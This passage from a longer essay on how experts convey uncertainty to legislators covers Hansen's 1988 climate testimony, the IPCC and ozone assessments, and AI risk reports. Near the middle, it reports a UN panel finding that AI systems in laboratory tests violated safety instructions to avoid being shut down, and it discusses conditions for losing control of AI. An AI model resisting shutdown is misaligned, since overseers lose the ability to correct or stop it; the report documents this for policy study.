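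In his memoirs, Hansen calls Shabecoff's article accurate and complains instead about the many reports that said he blamed the drought on the greenhouse effect. Hansen's defenders also attached the 99 per cent to the cause of the warming. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist who testified to a House subcommittee in May 1989, did so in a passage correcting other people's misreadings of Hansen (Schneider, in *Global Warming*).

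The mistaken belief that Hansen had blamed the drought on the greenhouse effect did more damage. According to Schneider, many atmospheric scientists had never seen what Hansen said and accepted the media's version. In the autumn of 1988, Kevin Trenberth and his colleagues calculated that unusually cool water in the equatorial Pacific might have distorted the jet stream and steered storms away from the United States. Newspapers then reported that the greenhouse effect had not caused the drought, though neither Hansen nor any other qualified scientist Schneider knew of had claimed that it had.

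### What his colleagues objected to

Other scientists understood Hansen and still thought he had gone too far. On the morning of the hearing, a senior NASA scientist told a meeting that "no respectable scientist" would say that anyone had detected man-made warming. Hansen replied that he knew one who was about to say so. Fred Wood, of Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, called Hansen's figure of 99 per cent "an extreme position not held by most". A speaker in the Australian Capital Territory's assembly quoted Wood's remark two years later (ACT Hansard (1990)).

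Schneider thought scientists would need another decade, or possibly two, to be sure they had detected the greenhouse signal. Temperature records had gaps and faults, and data on other possible causes, such as changes in the sun's output, were incomplete. One suspected fault was that cities had grown up around many weather stations and raised their readings. Schneider showed that this could not account for the trend, because correcting the global record by as much as the American one needed would still leave about 0.5°C of warming over the past century. He was worried about climate change despite this uncertainty, because he relied more on the well-tested physics of greenhouse gases than on recent temperatures.

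The best-known account of the dispute is Richard Kerr's article in *Science*, "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat", which All Our Yesterdays' *June 2, 1989* (2022) calls a good article with a bad title. Kerr had attended a workshop in Amherst, Massachusetts, where Hansen defended his testimony. As Hansen quotes the article, one participant told Kerr that in a secret ballot most of those present would say the greenhouse warming was probably there. Another said it bothered many of them that a scientist was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves". Kerr concluded that they mostly objected to Hansen's lack of qualifiers and did not think he was demonstrably wrong. "Probably" is weaker than "a high degree of confidence", but the difference is much smaller than the article's title suggests.

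Hansen conceded to Kerr that with so weak a signal "anyone can disagree with me". But he thought the complaint about imprecise models missed the point, since his claim that the world was warming came from thermometer readings. That is a good answer on the warming itself, but a less convincing one on Washington's summers, because those percentages came directly from his model.

Hansen later blamed the objections on what he called scientific reticence. He argued that researchers who raise a false alarm are penalized right away, when colleagues review their next paper or grant proposal, while nobody is penalized for staying quiet about a real danger. In a 2007 essay he wrote that the same reticence was keeping specialists from saying how far the sea might rise. According to *John Chafee's 1986 Climate Hearings* (Majkut 2016), the historian Theodore Rabb had made a similar complaint to senators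 in June 1986. Rabb had watched scientists speak plainly on the first day of a hearing and retreat into complexity on the second, and he told the committee that waiting for complete certainty was chasing a "chimera".

Reticence can explain why other scientists said less than they believed, but it takes later evidence to show that Hansen's confidence was justified. RealClimate's *30 years after Hansen’s testimony* (2018) compared the temperature record with simulations of a world without human influence and found that actual temperatures had left the simulated 95 per cent range by about 1978. Even with the natural variability doubled, every year after 1985 was more than three standard deviations warmer than the simulations. The article concluded that Hansen was right but had gone "out on a little bit of a limb", because neither he nor his critics had such simulations in 1988.

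### Scoring the scenarios

Hansen had also told the senators that 1988 would be the warmest year on record unless an improbable cooling set in. State of the Planet's *James Hansen's Climate Warning, 30 Years Later* (2018) confirms that it was. The longer forecasts took decades to check. Nobody knew how emissions would develop, so his group had run its model on three scenarios, each with different assumptions about the growth of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate.

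A RealClimate post by Gavin Schmidt compares all three with what happened. Schmidt now has Hansen's old job, so he is not a disinterested judge, but he links to the data. Forcing, in the last column, is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by these gases and other influences.

| Scenario | Assumption | Warming per decade, 1984–2017 | Forcing since 1984 against best estimate of reality |
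|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Business as usual" | 0.33°C | Almost twice as large |
| B | Intermediate | 0.28°C | 20–30 per cent too large |
| C | Net growth of the gases stops by 2000 | 0.16°C | About 40 per cent too small |
| Observed | | 0.19 or 0.21°C, depending on the dataset | |

The margin of error on each trend is 0.03°C. Scenario B therefore warmed between a third and a half too fast. The group may have assumed too much greenhouse gas, or the model may have been too sensitive to it. To estimate what the model would have projected with the right forcing, Schmidt cut scenario B's trend by 20 to 30 per cent and got 0.20 to 0.22°C per decade, very close to the observations. Strictly, removing an overshoot of 20 to 30 per cent means dividing by 1.2 to 1.3, which gives 0.22 to 0.23°C. On either calculation, the assumed forcing explains most of the error. The remainder suggests that the model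 was somewhat too sensitive. It warmed by 4.2°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide, and Schmidt roughly estimates that 3.6°C would have fitted better.

Nearly all of scenario B's excess forcing came from CFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases as well as a threat to ozone. The group had designed its scenarios in 1983, four years before governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs. Hansen's projection showed too much warming partly because governments had acted on Rowland and Molina's warning. Scenario C came closest to the measured trend, but its forcing was much too small, so the match was partly luck.

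All three scenarios were more accurate than a forecast that temperatures would stay at their 1964 to 1983 average. Such a forecast is easy to beat in a warming world, though in 1988 many people would still have expected no change. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather, Schmidt and two colleagues applied a similar method to 17 projections published since 1970. Ten agreed with the observed warming without adjustment, and 14 did once the researchers allowed for errors in forcing.

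A senator could easily have mistaken scenario A for Hansen's forecast. In November 1987 Hansen had told the same committee that, if forced to choose, he would call scenario B the most plausible, though he guessed that the world was heading somewhere between A and B. He did not repeat this in his spoken statement in 1988, and he labelled scenario A "business as usual", which sounds like a prediction of what will happen if nobody acts. Ten years later a critic showed Congress only scenario A and declared the forecast a failure.

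### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Hansen had testified on the same subject in 1986 and 1987, and hardly anyone noticed. The Washington Post ran one article on the 1986 testimony and none on the 1987 testimony, and the New York Times covered neither. *Accommodating Climate Change Science* (Besel 2013) attributes this largely to his hedging. In 1988 Hansen began with his conclusions, whereas in 1986 he had begun with the capabilities and limitations of climate models, and Senator John Chafee had to ask him to slow down.

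Hansen's 1988 speech contained more than the one sentence on uncertainty that Besel counts. In the transcript, he also calls the model "an imperfect tool" and asks for more data on the pattern of warming. The bigger change from 1987 was that he put his conclusions first and left his doubts until later. The 1987 hearing took place on a rainy November day, and Hansen afterward suggested holding the next one in summer. In 1988 the presiding senator, Timothy Wirth, moved him to the front in case the television cameras left early. Because the heat, drought and timing also differed, one successful hearing cannot show how much the wording mattered.

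Experiments can isolate the effect of wording. Besel cites a study by Avon Crismore and William Vande Kopple in which readers whose passages contained hedges learned the most. In another study, Jakob Jensen found that caveats in news stories about cancer research made readers trust both the scientists and the journalists more. In the largest test, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported in 2020 on five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read facts on subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the researchers expressed the uncertainty in words rather than as a numerical range.

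In 2019 Lauren Howe and colleagues gave a representative sample of Americans predictions about rising seas. People who saw both a best and a worst case trusted scientists more than people who saw only the central prediction, but adding only a worst case did not raise trust. The gain also disappeared when people read that storm surges made the full effects impossible to quantify. An AI witness who can describe a worst case but cannot put limits on the likely outcome is in much the same position as the scientists in the versions that did not raise trust.

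Readers also misinterpret words such as "likely". The United Nations climate panel uses "very likely" to mean a probability of at least 90 per cent. When David Budescu and colleagues tested the panel's vocabulary in 24 countries, readers took such phrases to mean something closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended. Their interpretations were more accurate when the numerical range appeared beside the phrase. Reporters made the opposite error with Hansen's "high degree of confidence", replacing it with the 99 per cent from a neighbouring claim. All these experiments tested ordinary readers, however, and a senator from a coal-producing state may react differently.

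### Numbers from AI witnesses

Daniel Kokotajlo introduced his estimate of a 50 per cent chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 with the words "I personally would guess". This is a subjective probability, which expresses his degree of belief and was not calculated from a measured frequency or a tested model. Jacob Coxon's "more likely than not" for humanity losing control of AI is also a subjective probability. Hansen could divide a measured warming by a measured fluctuation, whereas nobody can calculate how often industries hand their research over to AI within two years, because there is no record of many earlier cases. Kokotajlo does have evidence, such as his observation that AI now writes almost all the code at the leading companies, but no formula converts that evidence into a probability of 50 per cent.

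A subjective probability is also hard to check. One common method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so that a lower score is better. A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 in either case:

(0.5 − 1)² = (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25

A witness who gives a probability of 90 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. The result of this one forecast at the end of 2028 will be very weak evidence about Kokotajlo's judgement. Only a long series of forecasts could show whether events he gives even odds happen about half the time, and AI forecasters often revise their dates before those dates arrive.

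People can also attach a witness's number to a different claim, as they did with Hansen's. Kokotajlo's figure is for automated research rather than disaster, and Coxon's phrase is for loss of control rather than extinction. The Indian Express opened its report of the hearing by saying Coxon had left Anthropic over concerns that AI could lead to human extinction by the end of the decade. Someone reading quickly could easily think he had called extinction more likely than not.

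Schneider made the best case for giving such numbers anyway. He told the House in 1989 that scientists help policymakers most when they estimate both the consequences and their likelihood, even if the likelihood is an expert's intuition. He gave such an estimate himself, calling a warming of several degrees within fifty years "a better-than-even bet". Whether the danger justifies acting now is a value judgement, and he thought scientists should label their views on that as personal. Legislators have to weigh a danger against the cost of preventing it, and if specialists refuse to estimate the odds, people who know less will do it instead. Giving a number also reveals disagreements that a phrase like "serious risk" would hide.

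But a guess can seem more authoritative when it appears among measured figures. "50 per cent" looks the same in a transcript whether it comes from a thousand observations or from one person's reading of a trend. Saying "I guess", as Kokotajlo did, reduces this risk, though a reporter may leave the phrase out. In a study Besel cites, Eleanor Singer found that journalists had dropped some qualifying statements from 60 per cent of their stories on research.

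Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI did not give the New York City Council a number for the risk, arguing that even 1 per cent would be unacceptable. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a 1 per cent risk is small enough to ignore. But it does not help a council decide how much to give up for safety, since a measure that looks excessive at 1 per cent may look reasonable at 20. OpenAI's own standard requires a similar judgement. Dwyer said companies should not train models without "an extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control. Somebody at the company has to decide whether a case that leaves a 1 per cent chance of failure is strong enough, and legislators cannot question that decision unless they know the number.

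## Consensus assessment reports behind the witness

Hansen conceded that anyone could disagree with him, and in 1988 he had no joint report to show that other scientists agreed. In a consensus assessment, many appointed experts state together what the evidence supports and how sure they are, so a senator can no longer dismiss the finding as one person's opinion. But the group may not go as far as the witness would. In 1990 the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) stated as certain that human emissions were strengthening the greenhouse effect. It also said that detecting the effect unequivocally in temperature records would probably take a decade or more. Hansen could have quoted the first finding in his support, but the second contradicted his main claim that the effect had already been detected.

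A federal court has also accepted assessments as a basis for regulation. When the EPA found in 2009 that greenhouse gases endanger public health, it relied mainly on reports by the IPCC and two American scientific bodies. Opponents argued that it had handed its judgement to these bodies. The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed in 2012, saying that the agency did not have to "re-prove the existence of the atom" each time it considered a scientific question. The EPA revoked the finding in February 2026, arguing mainly that it had exceeded its legal powers.

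### The ozone assessments

The National Academy of Sciences kept revising its forecasts after its 1976 report on CFCs. It raised its estimate of eventual ozone loss from 7 per cent to about 16 in 1979, then cut it to between 5 and 9 in 1982 and to between 2 and 4 in 1984, largely because chemists kept remeasuring the reactions. Other governments commissioned their own reviews, so a government could pick whichever one suited its existing policy. A British review in 1979 used much the same models as the academy but emphasized their weaknesses.

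Robert Watson, who managed NASA's research on the upper atmosphere, set out to replace these reviews with a single one. NASA and two other American agencies sponsored it together with the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the European Commission and the West German research ministry. About 150 scientists from 11 countries divided up the subject and wrote the three-volume *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*. They found that the two main CFCs had nearly doubled in the atmosphere in ten years, although world production had hardly grown. Many of the scientists whom governments would otherwise have consulted had worked on the report, so it was hard for any delegation to bring a credible rival report to the treaty talks. Watson testified at John Chafee's Senate hearings in June 1986.

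The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 made such reports routine. Article 6 requires the treaty's members to review their controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, and to convene expert panels at least a year before each review. Governments do not approve the scientific panel's text. The first panels reported in 1989. In June 1990 governments tightened the treaty from halving CFC production to ending it by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. A legislator with doubts in 1987 could therefore vote for modest controls, knowing that the treaty had already scheduled another review of the science.

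### How the IPCC reaches a sentence

Limits on carbon dioxide affect far more of the economy than limits on CFCs, and governments wanted more say in the assessments behind them. WMO and UNEP founded the IPCC in 1988, and 195 governments now belong to it. It does no research of its own. Its authors assess published work, in these steps:

1. Governments agree on an outline and nominate authors. An elected bureau, made up mostly of scientists, chooses among the nominees.
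2. The authors write a first draft, and outside experts comment on it.
3. The authors write a second draft, on which both experts and governments comment. They have to answer every comment in writing. For the 2021 volume on the physical science, 234 authors dealt with more than 78,000.
4. Government delegates go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line and approve it by consensus. Authors are in the room and can reject wording that their chapters do not support.
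5. Governments accept the long chapters as a whole, without editing them.

Governments approve the summary of an IPCC report line by line, including sentences they dislike, so they cannot easily tell their own legislatures that it is the work of activists. But delegates can also remove material, as they did in Berlin in April 2014 with charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. The charts stayed in the underlying report.

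The IPCC also tells its authors which words to use. Stephen Schneider, who in 1989 had urged scientists to give Congress their best estimate of the odds, drafted the first full guidance with Richard Moss in 2000. Authors now use this scale for likelihood:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
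| More likely than not | Over 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". For findings that are hard to express as a probability, authors use a scale of confidence. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among studies as low, medium or high. They then use both ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high.

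The IPCC's likelihood terms have fixed definitions, which Hansen's "high degree of confidence" lacked, so readers can follow a judgement from one report to the next. After a cautious first statement in 1995, the IPCC said in 2001 that greenhouse gases had "likely" caused most of the recent warming, and in 2007 it changed this to "very likely". In 2013 it called a dominant human influence "extremely likely", and by 2021 it considered human-caused warming unequivocal.

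### Errors in both directions

This checking missed a gross error in the 2007 report. The chapter on Asia rated the likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 as "very high". The claim came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken it from a 1999 magazine article. Large glaciers cannot melt nearly that fast. Reviewers' queries about the passage received no proper follow-up, and the IPCC withdrew the claim only in January 2010. The claim never reached the summary that governments approved, but opponents used it to attack the whole report.

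The UN and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. Its committee concluded in August 2010 that the process had been successful overall. It called for stricter handling of unpublished sources, stronger oversight by editors to ensure that authors dealt with reviewers' comments, and a policy on conflicts of interest, which the IPCC lacked. It also criticised the IPCC's report on climate impacts for attaching "high confidence" to statements that had little evidence behind them or were too vague to refute.

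Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists more often understate change than exaggerate it. They cited sea level, which rose by about 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, although the IPCC's central projection had been less than 2. In 2007 the IPCC projected a further rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but this left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because the published models could not yet compute it. Brysse and her colleagues called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and attributed it to the restraint and scepticism that scientists expect of each other. Writing in a group may add to the effect, since the wording has to satisfy the most reluctant author.

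Defenders of caution can point out that one exaggerated passage about glaciers, in a volume of nearly a thousand pages, helped bring on an outside inquiry, while the low sea-level projection caused the IPCC much less trouble. If witnesses rely on an assessment's authority, the assessment has good reason to leave out claims that cannot be defended. But someone deciding how high to build a sea wall also needs to know how far the sea could rise if ice flows faster. The IPCC said in 2007 that its projected range excluded faster ice flow, but most people remembered only the range.

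### The International AI Safety Report

AI has had consensus assessments since 2024. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, 30 nations agreed to build a shared scientific account of the risks of frontier AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the work, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. His team published an interim version in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025, two short updates that October and November, and a second edition in February 2026.

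According to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), more than 100 experts contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the report's second edition. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the writers had full discretion over the content. In this respect, the report is more like the ozone assessments than the IPCC's. The UK government said that neither industry nor governments had any influence on the content of the 2025 edition, though the writers did consider comments from industry leaders.

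The *International AI Safety Report* makes no specific policy recommendations, as Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* points out, so a witness who wants a licensing agency has to argue for it without the report's support. The report does describe disagreements among experts. In the 2025 edition, some thought loss of control implausible in the next several years, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest chance but considered it severe enough to deserve attention. Neither Jacob Coxon, in saying "more likely than not", nor a witness who dismissed the danger could have cited this honest summary as support.

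### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Their annual report on non-military AI must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and they may also write briefs on particular topics. According to the panel's *FAQ*, the Secretary-General chose the 40 from more than 2,600 applicants, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Nobody at the UN reviews or approves their findings.

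Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, recounts in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that they wanted governments to have some way to guide the panel, and that richer countries fervently opposed it. The panel's independence from governments has not satisfied Washington. The Inquirer reported that Lovelace, an American official, said the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, and called the selection of members opaque. A senator who shares that view has a ready excuse to ignore the panel, which would be harder to use if the American government had approved the findings line by line.

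The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. In it, the panel (2026) warned that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that AI systems in laboratory tests had violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous". The slip suggests that they had to work quickly. Co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel peace laureate, said they had been deliberately cautious and had included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

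Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel's report gave catastrophic risk too much prominence and the everyday harms of existing AI too little. If they are right, a report can tilt towards alarm through its choice of topics even when every sentence is cautious. They also objected that the panel had smoothed over disagreements it was mandated to document. They wanted calibrated language like the IPCC's, so that readers could see how strong the evidence was for each claim.

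| | Ozone assessments | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | International teams of scientists | Government nominees whom a bureau selects | Over 100 experts under one chair | 40 members whom the General Assembly appoints |
| Role of governments | Use the findings in treaty reviews | Approve the summary line by line | Nominate advisers | Appoint the members |
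| Disagreement | Ranges of uncertainty | Defined terms for likelihood and confidence | Describes the competing views | Broad consensus, without listing dissent |
| Interval | At most four years | Six to seven years | About a year, plus updates | A year, plus briefs |
| Company data | Governments must report CFC production | Not central | No right of access | No right of access |

The two AI reports are less independent of each other than the table suggests, because Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Both also depend on what companies choose to reveal. The Montreal Protocol requires governments to report how much CFC their factories produce, but the UN panel's founding resolution gives it no right to see a company's logs or unreleased models. Tucker and colleagues noted that the panel warns about developers assessing their own systems, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers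 and groups close to them. By Oweke's count, four of the panel's 40 members have their main job at a large American technology company.

### Whether a yearly report can keep up

The IPCC can afford to be slow. At about 0.2°C a decade, the planet warms by some 0.13°C between one of its major reports and the next, which is about the size of the natural fluctuation in a typical year. For AI, the UN panel cites an estimate that the length of certain software tasks the best systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Over twelve months that means growth by a factor of between

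2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 and 2^(12/4) = 8

A legislator who reads a yearly report just before the next one appears may therefore be reading about systems that can only manage tasks an eighth as long as current systems can. The measure covers only some kinds of software work, and abilities such as deception need not grow at the same pace. But Bengio's team did run into this problem with its first full report. The team stopped writing in early December 2024, OpenAI announced results from a much stronger model later that month, and Bengio had to add a note about it before publication. In its first update, in October 2025, the team explained that the field was moving too fast for a single report a year.

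A yearly report also can't assess evidence until somebody publishes it. The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to act but may get it too late. The federal task force on ozone faced much the same problem in 1975, but it could rely on tested chemistry, and AI has no equivalent.

Before the Assembly set up the panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed reports every six months and special reports on timely topics. The Assembly allowed for special reports in the form of briefs, and the first, on 21 September 2026, covered the Hugging Face incident about two months after the break-in. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's announcement of the brief, named three conditions that together could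 cause people to lose control of an AI system: it has a goal its makers did not intend, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its surroundings let it do so. Bengio said all three had come together in a real system. The members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they did not consider that uncertainty reassuring.

The panel published the brief quickly for an international body, but in an unedited version, and Oweke notes that such briefs get less scrutiny than annual reports. The panel also had to rely on others' findings. The brief's counts of agents and messages, reported in dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, match those Chris Painter of METR gave senators nine days later, so both probably came from a shared source rather than separate counts. The next annual report is due in May 2027.

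### Assessments in the hearing room

Omaar's *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, delivered at one of Schumer's closed forums in December 2023, raised objections to an "IPCC for AI" before any AI assessment existed. Omaar argued that scientists understand the mechanisms of climate change well, whereas research on AI safety is young, so an AI panel might find only "a brittle consensus in a thin research environment". The 2025 report avoided a brittle consensus on loss of control by reporting that experts disagreed, but that gave legislators less information.

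Legislators have made little visible use of either AI report since. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that frontier AI is outpacing the ability to manage its risks. That is close to the UN panel's main warning, but the footnote supporting it cites the committee's own oral evidence. Andy Burnham quoted a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. In Washington, Painter described his own organisation's investigation, and senators could ask him how it had reached its figures, which they cannot do with a document.

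A joint report would help senators more with forecasts, because they cannot tell whether Kokotajlo's estimate of even odds that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028 is common or eccentric. When the brief came out, Bengio distinguished what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", and said that experts still disagree about the extrapolations, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. An assessment could at least publish the range of experts' estimates, so that senators could see where a witness's number falls.

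## Opposing witnesses in ozone and climate hearings

A committee chair can decide how divided a science appears to be by choosing the witnesses. Suppose that 97 of every 100 specialists accept a conclusion. Two specialists picked at random would disagree only about 6 per cent of the time (2 × 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.058). But a chair who promises to hear both sides invites one witness from each, and a committee member who knows only what those two say would think specialists are evenly divided. The witness from the minority is a contrarian witness, meaning one who rejects, rightly or wrongly, a conclusion that most published specialists accept.

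### Two against two on ozone, September 1995

After the Republicans won the House in 1994, some wanted to undo the phase-out of CFCs, which was due to finish at the end of 1995. Tom DeLay of Texas, the majority whip, introduced *H. R. 475* (1995), whose single operative sentence would have repealed the part of the Clean Air Act that protects ozone. John Doolittle of California wanted to postpone the ban until 2000. A House science subcommittee considered both bills on 20 September 1995. Its chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, intended to "hear from both sides equally", according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *Representatives Question Science Behind CFC Phaseout* (1995).

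Fred Singer, a physicist who ran his own policy group, and Sallie Baliunas, an astrophysicist, questioned the science. Robert Watson, by then at the White House science office, and Daniel Albritton of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) defended it. Singer testified that there was "no scientific consensus on ozone depletion" and that Washington had brought the ban forward because of a February 1992 NASA press conference about a possible ozone hole over the northern hemisphere. Watson replied that hundreds of scientists, some of them former sceptics, had written and reviewed the international assessments, and that a press release would hardly have swayed them.

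Questions from members showed how uneven the panel was. The chemist Robert Parson, whose account appears in *Junk science on ozone* (Quiggin, 2003), says it emerged that Baliunas had never published a refereed paper on stratospheric ozone. Singer complained that the assessments ignored his work, but Albritton pointed out that the latest one cited Singer's only recent refereed paper, a short comment. Parson adds that Baliunas seemed to concede a significant downward trend in global ozone. The Government Accountability Project (2012), a whistleblower group critical of the hearing, recounts that when a Democrat asked Doolittle which peer-reviewed articles he had consulted, he declined to get involved in "mumbo-jumbo".

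Kevin Fay, the most damaging witness for the bills, represented 250 companies and organisations that made or used CFCs. He said that in 1980 they had expected rigorous analysis to disprove the theory that CFCs deplete ozone, but that they changed their minds after taking part in the 1986 assessment. These companies had money, expertise and a strong motive to find a flaw in the theory.

Three weeks later Rowland, Molina and Paul Crutzen won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. According to *Merchants of Doubt* (Oreskes and Conway, 2010), Singer accused the Swedish academy of making "a political statement". Quiggin credits the prize with the bills' defeat, but they were probably failing already. *Delaying Cfc Ban Considered*, a wire report in The Spokesman-Review from the time of the hearing, called their prospects "problematic at best".

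Singer's scientific case has held up badly. In 1989 he argued that volcanoes and other natural sources supplied much of the chlorine in the stratosphere. Rowland answered in 1993 that El Chichón's 1982 eruption had raised hydrogen chloride there by less than 10 per cent, and Pinatubo's larger 1991 eruption by even less, whereas the level had climbed steadily in the quiet years between them. The critics did better on the Arctic, where no ozone hole formed in 1992. Baliunas wrote that one could not occur there. Quiggin says this claim stood for about three years, but scientists did not report an Arctic loss comparable to the Antarctic hole until 2011.

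### One scenario out of three, July 1998

Patrick Michaels, a climatologist at the University of Virginia and a fellow of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, testified to the House Small Business Committee on 29 July 1998. In his statement, published by the Cato Institute (1998), he said that Hansen's model had predicted 0.45°C of warming between 1988 and 1997. Surface thermometers showed 0.11°C. Michaels called the forecast "an astounding failure".

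The 0.45°C came from scenario A, the one with the fastest growth in greenhouse gases, and Michaels did not mention the other two. He later said in his defence that he had wanted to test the common assumption of constant exponential growth, and that Hansen had called scenario A "business as usual". Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate sceptics, concedes that the label was arguably a poor choice. But emissions had not followed that path, and the forcing in those ten years was slightly below even scenario C's, so Michaels's comparison was a poor test of whether the model responds correctly to a given amount of gas.

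His arithmetic was also fragile. He compared two single years, so the result depends heavily on where the comparison starts. Climate Change Psychology's *Pat Michaels* (2010) reproduces a critic's calculation that begins with 1987, which was 0.07°C cooler than 1988:

0.11 + 0.07 = 0.18°C

On that basis scenario A warmed about two and a half times as much as the real world, instead of four times as much.

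Michaels also cited weather balloon and satellite data showing that the lower atmosphere had cooled. Two weeks after he spoke, Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel reported in *Nature* that the satellites had been slowly losing altitude, which created a false cooling trend in their data. After correction, the satellite record showed slight warming. The balloon data still showed cooling, though natural variation can easily outweigh a trend over so short a period.

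Michaels also forecast about 1.0°C of warming for the next century, or 0.1°C a decade. The planet has since warmed about twice as fast. Hansen's scenario B overestimated the warming but was slightly closer than Michaels's forecast.

The committee's chairman, Jim Talent, said that predictions of global warming rested on "the pretense of a consensus", according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group that welcomed the hearing. Twenty years later, Michaels and Ryan Maue did describe all three scenarios in an article for The Wall Street Journal (2018).

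### Three against one, March 2017

The House science committee questioned four academics on 29 March 2017. According to Thomas (2017), the Republican majority had invited Judith Curry, John Christy and Roger Pielke Jr., and the Democrats had invited Michael Mann. Mann complained that he alone represented the mainstream. "That's 25 percent", he said, "a far cry from 97 percent" (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Climate Science*, 2017). If members had picked four witnesses at random from a field in which 97 per cent agree, the chance of getting three dissenters and one supporter would have been about 1 in 10,000.

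But Mann's count is unfair to Pielke. A political scientist who studies disasters, Pielke argued that there was little evidence that greenhouse gases had made hurricanes, floods, droughts or tornadoes more frequent or intense, and he cited the IPCC in support. His claim was close to the assessments of its time, and if he belongs with the mainstream, the panel was two against two. Later findings fit some parts of his claim better than others. In 2021 the IPCC still had low confidence in a human influence on floods worldwide, but it found that the share of hurricanes reaching the strongest categories had probably risen and that warming had worsened some kinds of drought in some regions.

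Curry, who had just resigned from the Georgia Institute of Technology, testified that the IPCC's high confidence was not justified. She had supported its consensus until 2009, when leaked emails between climate scientists persuaded her that she had fallen into groupthink. She said scientists disagreed about whether greenhouse gases were the dominant cause of recent warming. In Climate Feedback's *Scientists’ reactions to House Science Committee hearing*, Timothy Osborn of the University of East Anglia called this incorrect, because assessments consistently find that greenhouse gases are the dominant cause. The IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was that people had caused 1.07°C of warming since the late nineteenth century, compared with 1.06°C observed. The human contribution can exceed the observed warming because natural influences may have cooled the planet slightly.

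Christy compared 32 groups of climate models with balloon and satellite measurements of the air high above the tropics, and showed that the models warmed too fast. The IPCC acknowledged in 2021 that models still overestimated warming in the upper tropical atmosphere by at least 0.1°C a decade, partly because they had the pattern of sea temperatures wrong. But Christy also said that a statistical model he had worked on could largely reproduce the trend without extra greenhouse gases, so "Mother Nature" alone could cause it. A curve that fits past temperatures can't establish that, since many combinations of natural cycles will fit a 38-year record whether or not they caused the warming.

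### Who gets invited, and who pays them

Three hearings chosen for their notoriety cannot show what testimony Congress usually hears. The sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap counted 287 testimonies at 37 major hearings on global warming from 1990 to 1997. Fellows of three conservative think tanks gave nine of them. They gave three from 1990 to 1994 and six from 1995 to 1997, after Republicans took control of Congress, so the annual rate more than tripled, though from a very low level.

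Liu, Vedlitz and colleagues (2015), in *Scientists' views and positions on global warming and climate change*, classified 1,350 testimonies from 253 hearings between 1969 and 2007. Scientists gave 752 of these and took a position on whether the climate was changing in 446. In 384 of those (86 per cent), they said it was. Even in Republican-controlled Congresses, 75 per cent of scientists' testimonies that expressed a view accepted both the warming and a human role in it. Liu and colleagues concluded that conflicting testimony could not explain why Congress was so divided.

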